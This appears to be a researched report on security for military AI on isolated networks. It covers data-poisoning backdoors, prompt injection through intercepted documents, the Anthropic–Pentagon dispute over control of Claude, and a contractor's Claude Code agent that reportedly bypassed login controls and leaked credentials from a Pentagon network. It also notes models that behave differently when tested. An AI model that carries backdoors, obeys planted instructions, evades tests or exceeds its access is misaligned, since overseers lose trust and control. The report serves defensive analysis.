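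The model also depends on ordinary programs that load the weights, fetch documents and display the answers. A bug in one of these could show a user a file they should not see or attach an answer to the wrong report. Eight suppliers bring more of this code onto the network than one did, and each program needs its own inspection and updates.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can tamper with a model long before it reaches the Pentagon. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data to make the finished model misbehave. The most worrying version is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Since companies take much of their training data from the public web, an attacker may only have to publish malicious pages there.

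Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

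The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set of training data. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and ran every set-up three times, producing 72 models. They then gave the models 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger disrupted their writing.

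The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the total, so a bigger model offered no extra protection.

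The result also held for fine-tuning, a later stage in which companies use a smaller set of examples to shape a model's behaviour. The researchers used poisoned examples at this stage to plant a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

It is less certain that a backdoor would survive in a commercial model. The researchers did not test whether one planted at the beginning of training would last through the safety training that companies do afterwards, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Their largest model was also small compared with leading commercial ones. The backdoor they tested made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure. A hostile government would probably want something subtler, such as a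 model that overlooks one kind of missile launcher, and that might take many more documents. The study is good evidence that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but much weaker evidence that anyone could sabotage a model the Pentagon uses.

An air gap does little to stop such an attack, because the backdoor is part of the weights and arrives with them. Like the makers of Stuxnet, the attacker doesn't need any data to come back out. Isolation does make the attack less certain to work, because the attacker can't see whether the backdoor survived and still needs a way to get the trigger to the model.

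### Text written by an adversary

Intelligence work gives an adversary a way to deliver that trigger. Analysts use models to read intercepted messages, captured files and foreign websites, some of them written by the people the analysts are spying on. Cross-domain filters let this material through because it was collected on purpose. An adversary who suspects that US intelligence reads a certain channel can put any text there.

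An attacker may not need a backdoor. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is reading as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A captured memo might contain a line, perhaps in tiny or white type, instructing any AI system that reads it to describe the convoy in the next paragraph as a medical one. Developers train models to ignore such lines, and often succeed, but no known method works every time.

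The damage depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries, as Claude did in Kahn's account, could mislead an analyst, but the analyst might still catch the error by opening the original memo. An agent that can send messages or change records might act on the planted line before anyone read the memo. Limiting a model's connections inside the network is therefore a more useful defence against this attack than isolating the network from outside.

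### Testing before deployment

Anthropic pointed out in a court filing, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that the Pentagon can test a model before installing it. Testing is good at finding common errors. If a model misreads one satellite image in twenty, a few hundred images with known answers will show it. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model behaves normally unless a tester happens to use the trigger, and there are too many possible trigger phrases to try them all. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

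Thorough testing also takes time and trained people. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon expanded its list of suppliers from one to eight without adding enough staff or facilities to evaluate their models, and that a presidential memorandum in June reinforced the pressure to deploy within a month. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They think haste could be self-defeating, because operators will learn to distrust and work around a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied.

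Hegseth's strategy relies partly on a different kind of test: give people the tools, collect their feedback within days and improve the product quickly. Software companies have worked this way for years, and it suits office work, where someone who asked for a travel form can see at once if it is wrong. It suits targeting much less well, because an officer may not learn that a model misidentified a building until after the strike, and may never learn it if nobody investigates.

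## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who controls a deployed model

Anthropic lost its place on US classified networks in 2026 because it could not agree with the Pentagon on who decides how the military may use Claude. The dispute led to two lawsuits, in which judges had to consider whether a supplier can alter or stop a model on a network the supplier cannot reach.

### Two limits in a contract

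Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. Military customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. At the time, the Pentagon did not regard the limits as a security risk.

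In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made the Pentagon's position a general rule and required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the episode gave the Pentagon reason to fear that Anthropic might disable Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and its chief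 executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The evidence before the California court did not show whether the executive who raised the question was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier from defence work on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

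The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

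### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael explained the Pentagon's fear in a memo dated 2 March, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In a declaration to the California court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

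Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, said in a sworn statement that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. He said Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to its contractor, and that a deployed model does not change or degrade by itself. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude as a software firm would patch a word processor, so it has to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Axios reported that Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no view of the deployed model and no "kill switch".

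The government did not rebut Ramasamy's account, although the Pentagon controls the networks and was auditing the Anthropic software already on them for malicious code. It never told the court that it had found any. In a second declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about a shutdown and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

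Anthropic therefore could not have switched Claude off in the middle of an operation. The companies that host a model are better placed to do that than its developer, because they operate the computers it runs on.

### Updates and trained refusals

The Pentagon had a better argument about the next model, because each replacement gives the supplier another chance to change how the model behaves. At the appeals court's hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it did not matter whether the judges considered the current Claude or its successor, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the exchange. Hegseth's strategy requires new models within 30 days of release, so the Pentagon could not protect itself by keeping one version of Claude forever.

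Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each version of Claude and decides whether to install it. Testers would notice an obvious change, such as a new version refusing ordinary planning work, but would probably miss a hidden backdoor. However, any supplier could plant a backdoor, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was how much the government trusted them, and it had no evidence that Anthropic had ever planned sabotage.

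Refusals are a separate problem. Anthropic openly trains Claude to decline certain requests, and because this training is part of the model's weights, the refusals still work on an air-gapped network. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A similar fix could take much longer on a classified network.

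Pentagon officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This fear is reasonable. The Pentagon can reduce the danger by testing a model on realistic tasks beforehand and keeping another company's model ready, but it cannot test every request an officer might make.

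Michael also gave the court some evidence that Anthropic had wanted a say in operations. He said that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer would have no time to make that call if a swarm of drones were approaching a base and only an autonomous weapon could react quickly enough. The arrangement would also have depended on the Pentagon's honesty, because Anthropic could not have seen whether an officer used Claude without calling. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operational decisions.

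### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because Congress requires cases under one of the laws to go to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | California, under the older law | D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| 26 March | The judge temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
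| 8 April | | The court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | The judge rules for Anthropic and sets the designation aside | |
| 25 September | | Three judges rule for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or maliciously add an unwanted function to it. Judge Lin, in California, held that this refers to covert acts and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, and he was still trying to reach a deal the day after the designation became formal. By April officials were discussing how the government could use Mythos,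 a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Judge Lin thought people who really feared sabotage would not have behaved like this.

The 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job. Katsas wrote for the majority that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, he considered manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority thought Anthropic's control over training was enough, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI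 systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority also rejected the claim that Anthropic was punished for its speech. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it more work anyway. Officials acted against it only when it refused the contract term. This is good evidence that the refusal started the conflict. It does less to explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military when he could have bought another model.

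Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning is persuasive because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reasoning would let the Pentagon designate any developer that does. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly objects to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

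The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, but other federal agencies may still use its products. The California ruling stands because the D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with it under the narrower law. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because the circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

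Meanwhile the Pentagon had been replacing Claude. In early March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which gave them until the beginning of September. Vincent reported that on 10 September about 90% of the work had been moved and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on Maven had moved months earlier.

The Pentagon kept using Claude for at least six months after calling it an unacceptable risk, including during the war with Iran. Amodei had offered to keep supplying models and engineering support at nominal cost until the Pentagon had replaced them. The delay weakens the Pentagon's claim that the danger was urgent. It also supports Michael's argument against relying on one supplier, because a customer that needs half a year to switch has little power to refuse the supplier's terms.

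### Elected government against the limits of the technology

The Pentagon's strongest argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public has no such power over the executives of an AI company. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also has a practical argument. If each of eight suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning a lawful mission would have to work out which lists applied and how each company interpreted them.

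Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

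However, "all lawful purposes" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Amodei pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Analysts who assembled these records by hand could profile only a limited number of people. A model removes most of that labour, so the government could profile almost everyone without breaking any law. The Pentagon can also rewrite the main US rules on autonomous weapons, because they are its own policy.

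Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument. Voters can't punish a government for a surveillance programme they don't know about, and the members of Congress who are told about it may be unable to discuss it in public.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, writing that they might one day be critical to national defence but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work on the problem with the Pentagon, which did not accept. Anthropic knows a good deal about how Claude fails because it trains and tests the model, but that is a better reason to warn a customer than to overrule one. The Pentagon does its own testing and has to answer for the weapons it fires. A limit based on reliability should also end when the models become reliable enough, and the two sides could have written a test for that into the contract.

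Anthropic's position is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. The Pentagon has its own reasons to avoid a weapon that might attack US troops, although these do less to protect civilians near a target. It has much less reason to avoid surveillance that works. The Americans who would be watched are not parties to the contract, and an intelligence office that gained useful information from their records would have little incentive to stop.

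### Safeguards that work behind an air gap

The Pentagon had most of the practical control over Claude because the model ran on isolated networks, even while lawyers argued over who had the authority. Once Claude was on a classified network, only people with access to that network could see what it was doing or turn it off. Anthropic couldn't see or correct Claude's mistakes, and its two limits on Claude's use were very hard to enforce. If an office had used Claude to profile Americans, the company would have found out only if somebody told it.

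OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI relies on its own filters and security-cleared engineers inside the network. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed these arrangements as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views.

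| Safeguard | Does it work on an isolated network? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract limits (Anthropic) | Only if the customer obeys them | The supplier cannot see a breach |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes, because they are part of the weights | The model cannot check what a user tells it, and correcting a mistaken refusal takes a new version |
| Filters that the supplier operates (OpenAI) | Yes, if they run on the same network | They may miss misuse that is spread over many requests |
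| Cleared engineers (OpenAI) | Yes, if the Pentagon gives them access | They depend on the customer for that access |
| Monitoring or shutdown from the supplier's offices | No | It needs a connection to the outside |

The memo was too dismissive of OpenAI's filters, because they can work behind an air gap and could block some plainly forbidden requests. They are less suited to stopping the two uses that Anthropic wanted to prevent. Mass surveillance can consist of millions of ordinary requests, each for a summary of one person's records, and a filter that checks them one at a time may flag none of them. Nor can a filter determine from a request to identify a vehicle in a photograph whether a person or a missile will act on the answer. Keeping the model in the cloud gives some protection, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use it, but engineers could still connect the model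 to a weapon that has a link.

OpenAI's filters also give it more influence over a running model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A filter that blocked a lawful request would deny the Pentagon a function just as a trained refusal does, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would seem to cover filters too. The Pentagon chose OpenAI anyway, which suggests that it cared more about whether a supplier agreed to its terms than about how much technical access the supplier had.

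Google, which signed one of the May agreements, faces the same difficulty. Hegseth's strategy also requires "any lawful use" language in Google's contract, so the company probably cannot forbid a lawful use that it considers dangerous. It could enforce any narrower promise only with filters or staff inside the network. Employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

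Cleared engineers could notice things that a filter misses, such as a sudden rise in requests about people inside the United States. But they see only the compartments that the Pentagon admits them to, and the Pentagon can withdraw their access. An engineer who found a breach could report it to the officials in charge, but those officials might be responsible for it. She could not describe it to uncleared colleagues, even if they decided whether OpenAI should keep supplying the model.

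## Outside access to Pentagon systems: a contractor's AI agent and engineers in China

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it feared what a supplier might do to a model on a network the supplier could not reach. In two other cases, people with permission to work on Pentagon systems gave outsiders a way to reach those systems. A contractor reportedly connected one system to a personal AI agent, and Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain others for nearly a decade.

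### A personal AI agent on NIPRNet

WIRED reported the first case on 29 October 2026, relying on unnamed sources. *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its account. A contractor working for Accenture, a consulting company, connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. The system holds controlled unclassified information and runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. Several intelligence agencies use it.

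The contractor gave the agent a working login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the usual login controls. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf. It also used the internet for its work, and in doing so appears to have sent login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

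The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already flagged that website as high risk. A flaw on the site could let attackers feed instructions to an AI coding agent and steal credentials, although IBTimes UK points out that there is no public evidence that anyone used it in this case. The agent ran for two months before someone identified it and fixed the vulnerability, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026).

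The network was unclassified, and WIRED reported no sign that hackers had entered a classified system. Accenture said the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It did not say who had investigated, or whether it was denying that the contractor ever made the connection. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Some coverage overstates the evidence. *It's 100 percent a national security threat* (Collins, 2026) presents the leak as a fact in its headline, while WIRED's sources said only that it appears to have happened.

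The sources also said that Accenture should have told the government within 72 hours and at first did not. Nobody has publicly established whether the reporting rule applied. Matt Triner, who founded a Washington technology consultancy, told WIRED that a company would certainly need to report an incident like this, but that contractors can fear losing work if they do. The Pentagon nonetheless relies on contractors to report breaches.

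The contractor may simply have wanted a better tool. MeriTalk reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon asked companies to offer AI coding tools because its developers lacked standard access to products common in private industry. People who use good AI tools at home will be tempted to bring them to work if the approved ones are worse or don't exist.

An agent with a person's login is hard to supervise. The system's records would probably show the work under the contractor's account, so a manager who checked them might think the contractor had done it. Data also leaves the network, because the model behind a personal Claude Code account runs on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic could therefore have cut off this agent if it had known where the agent was working. It could not do the same with Claude Gov.

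### How digital escorts worked

The second case has much better evidence, including statements from named former Microsoft staff and from the company itself. In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that Microsoft used "digital escorts" to maintain Pentagon cloud systems. These were US workers with security clearances who typed commands supplied by engineers abroad, some in China.

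When a system needed work, an engineer in China took on the job by filing an online ticket. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as changing a firewall or installing an update, and sent the commands. The escort then copied and pasted them into the Pentagon's system.

Microsoft created this arrangement because the Pentagon required anyone with access to its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Pentagon officials had suggested that the company hire Americans to do the maintenance. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, said this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

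The escorts worked on systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* refers to classified networks, but this is probably a mistake, because DISA also said the escorts worked only in unclassified environments.

Escorts were allowed to refuse a command, or to end a session if they suspected something, but most lacked the knowledge to tell when they should. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised for escorts with a secret clearance and called particular technical skills "nice to have". The job paid $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*. ProPublica's reporters found more than 100 people who seemed to have done such work or been employed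 by Insight Global, most of whom had recently left the military.

Matthew Erickson, an engineer who helped to build the system, told ProPublica that if an engineer sent a program called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escort "would have no idea". Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges with engineers in China each month, which is a manageable number for people who understand the commands. But escorts who didn't understand a command would have struggled to judge whether it was safe, even with more time.

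### The case for the escorts

Microsoft said its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. Escorts received training, staff in the United States reviewed requests, and automatic checks scanned code for vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said the remaining risk was minimal. Erickson also thought that an engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems, and that an escort at least provided "a recording and a witness".

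Crowley saw no reason to treat the cloud differently from other software, since governments already run a great deal of code that foreigners wrote. He asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in another supplier's product, and the official could not say.

A live command is riskier than a line of code in a finished product, though he was right that the government was inconsistent. A company can test a product for months and give the same version to thousands of customers, any of whom may find a fault, whereas a command pasted into a Pentagon server takes effect at once and perhaps nobody else will ever see it. An escort told ProPublica that someone would certainly catch a harmful update eventually, but perhaps not before it did damage.

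Chinese law also gives officials broad powers to collect data, and an engineer there would find it hard to refuse a request from the security services. Harry Coker, a former CIA and NSA executive, said he would have loved such access as a spy. Nobody has publicly shown that any of Microsoft's engineers in China attacked or spied on the Pentagon, but the poor supervision makes this less reassuring.

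The people who were supposed to judge the arrangement's risks also missed it. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about it and probably should have. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts, but ProPublica found that the security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025 mentioned neither China nor foreign engineers. A former Insight Global contractor had complained to a Pentagon hotline in 2024. DISA's inspector general closed the case and passed the information to management.

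Accreditation depends heavily on what a supplier chooses to explain. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* describes another example, in which federal reviewers said they could not vouch for a Microsoft government cloud because its documentation was poor. The government authorised it anyway, with a warning to agencies. Suppliers choose and pay the outside firms that help review their products.

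### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Microsoft announced within days of the investigation that engineers in China would no longer support Pentagon cloud systems. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Pentagon's cloud contracts. In August he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, demanded an outside audit covering code submitted by Chinese nationals, and opened an inquiry into whether the engineers had harmed national security. When ProPublica asked in December how these inquiries were going, the Pentagon did not reply.

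Security rules introduced in September 2025 limit work on Pentagon clouds to people from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give access to, according to ProPublica. Companies must also record the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country, and every command. The requirement for qualified escorts addresses the central problem, but it will be expensive to meet because people with those skills can earn far more than $18 an hour.

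In December Congress wrote the ban into law. It covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and applies even if an American supervises the work. Summaries differ on whom it excludes. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* says it excludes citizens of those countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it excludes people physically located there. Only GovWin's reading would exclude a Chinese citizen who works at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle.

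Escorting continued. Hegseth had written that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain Pentagon systems, but the Pentagon later told ProPublica that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their nationality. Microsoft also uses engineers in India and the European Union for this work. An escort who can't read a command can't judge whether it is safe, even if it comes from an engineer in a friendly country, and a hacker could take over that engineer's account.

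### The 2026 rules on AI-written code

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon approved an instruction on software, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September. It encourages programmers to use AI, which it calls "a significant force multiplier", but makes them fully accountable for any code the AI writes. They must treat such code as unverified and keep a record of which models they used.

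| Rule | Effect in a case like Accenture's |
| --- | --- |
| Programmers may enter non-public code and system details only into approved AI tools on Pentagon systems | Forbids the use of a personal Claude account |
| Approved tools must let officials audit their use and must not use Pentagon data to train outside models | None, because the tool was not approved |
| AI-written code must go through the same or similar review and security tests as other code | Might catch a flaw in the agent's code, but would not stop it sending out passwords |
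| Automated inventories of commercial software must help to detect unauthorised products | Might reveal the agent in less than two months |

The instruction clearly forbids what the contractor reportedly did, but probably would not have prevented it. WIRED reported that Pentagon staff were already barred from using Claude, and Anthropic's own terms prohibit bypassing login controls without permission. Someone who ignored those rules might well have ignored another. Better monitoring would have done more to prevent this, as would a good approved tool that left the contractor little reason to use a personal one.

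The instruction's AI rules also suit a tool that suggests code better than an agent that takes actions. They do not specify what kind of account an agent should have. If programmers had to give each agent its own account, with access to one project and no permission to create servers, a mistake would do less damage and the records would show which actions were the agent's.

Human approval is mandatory only for AI-written changes that affect security or safety. It is sensible to concentrate effort there, but someone has to identify those changes correctly, and the reviewer needs enough skill and time. A programmer who approves 5,000 lines from an agent in one morning is in much the same position as an escort who pastes in commands from engineers in China, even if the programmer could have understood each line by itself.

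### The development pipeline

A development pipeline is the series of mostly automatic steps that turns a programmer's code into a working program. The programmer saves the code in a shared store. Servers then assemble the program, test it and scan it for known flaws, and other software installs it. According to WIRED, the Pentagon often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet and JWICS. A weakness in an unclassified pipeline can therefore affect a secret network.

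An intruder who steals the password of a programmer working on mapping software could add a few lines that do nothing on NIPRNet but shift coordinates when the program runs on SIPRNet. The program would pass its tests on NIPRNet, and probably the cross-domain filter as well. The worm that crossed the air gap in 2008 had to be carried on a flash drive, but the Pentagon's normal delivery process would move this code across. There is no public evidence that this happened in either the Accenture or the Microsoft case.

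The Department of War instruction has some good defences against such an attack. It tells officials to protect pipelines as critical infrastructure and to have testers attack them as an enemy would. It also requires a verifiable record of where each program came from and how it was assembled, which makes it difficult to alter a program after it has entered the pipeline. But if the harmful code came in through a real programmer's account, the record would correctly show that the account submitted it and that nobody changed it afterwards.

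The instruction also promotes reuse by calling for software that can move between classification levels and directing officials to accept security evidence from earlier reviews instead of repeating them. This saves time, and a component that 50 programs share may get more careful attention than 50 separate ones. But a flaw that the first review misses can reach all 50 programs, perhaps on several networks.

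Keeping foreign engineers off the Pentagon's systems solves only part of this problem. Secret clouds closely copy commercial ones, so a Microsoft engineer abroad who is barred from Pentagon servers may still be able to write code that later reaches the secret version as an update. Unlike a pasted command, that code at least goes through the company's normal testing.

Testing software again on the secret network would catch some programs that behave differently there, but not one set to act on a particular date. Giving each program access only to the data it needs would limit the damage from any that the tests miss. The Pentagon could also write more of its software entirely on classified networks, but programmers there would still want to bring in public code libraries.

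## How China, France, Britain and Israel secure military AI

The Pentagon can choose between several leading AI companies, all of them American. Most other armed forces lack that choice, so they have to build models, adapt published ones or buy from abroad.

| | China | France | Britain | Israel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds the models? | Chinese companies, whose published models contractors adapt | A defence ministry agency and Mistral, a French company | The ministry's own teams, Google and other companies | Military engineers and US companies |
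| Where do they run? | Often on the military's own servers, as far as purchase notices show | Partly on a classified supercomputer near Paris | Partly on an isolated cloud supplied by Google | On military networks and, for some work, US companies' clouds |
| What separates them from public networks? | Secrecy measures that the law requires but does not describe | A secure site that the most sensitive models cannot leave | No connection to the internet or to Google | Access controls, in the case of Microsoft's cloud |
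| Who can inspect them? | Military and secrecy officials | The ministry, with some questioning by parliament | The ministry, under published rules | The military; Microsoft could see its own business records |
| What do officials promise about human control? | AI stays a tool of the commander | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | "Context-appropriate" human involvement | People approve the targets |

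### China's law on classified computers

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) sets three levels of state secret and gives the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, the power to decide what counts as a military secret. Until 2024, the law banned connecting a classified computer to the internet or any other public network. Since 1 May 2024, it has banned such connections only when they lack effective secrecy measures that meet state standards, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024).

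Chinese law therefore no longer requires an air gap in the strict sense. The change is sensible, since classified networks need data from outside and the Pentagon also allows controlled transfers. But the law does not describe the measures, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the separation is from the law alone. The armed forces may well be stricter than the law requires, because the Central Military Commission writes their detailed secrecy rules.

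Other provisions ban storing or processing state secrets on unclassified systems, which rules out typing them into a public chatbot. A classified system must pass an inspection before use and then undergo regular risk assessments. Officials must also guard against leaks caused by combining pieces of data that are harmless separately. Language models are very good at combining data in this way.

China's secrecy inspectors can read files, question staff, run technical tests and order an organisation to stop using unsafe equipment. These strong powers are for finding leaks. Like accreditation in the United States, the inspections do not measure how often a model misidentifies a ship. The Communist Party leads all secrecy work, so the inspectors are not independent of the leaders whose systems they inspect.

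### Open-weight models as a route to isolated use

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. A military contractor can copy the files onto a server with no outside connection, adapt the model with military data and run it there indefinitely, all without the developer's agreement or knowledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies, publish many of their models this way, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, can use them without negotiating terms, which the Pentagon had to do with Anthropic.

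The best public evidence that it does so comes from purchase notices. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found requests for software to support targeting, track submarines and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

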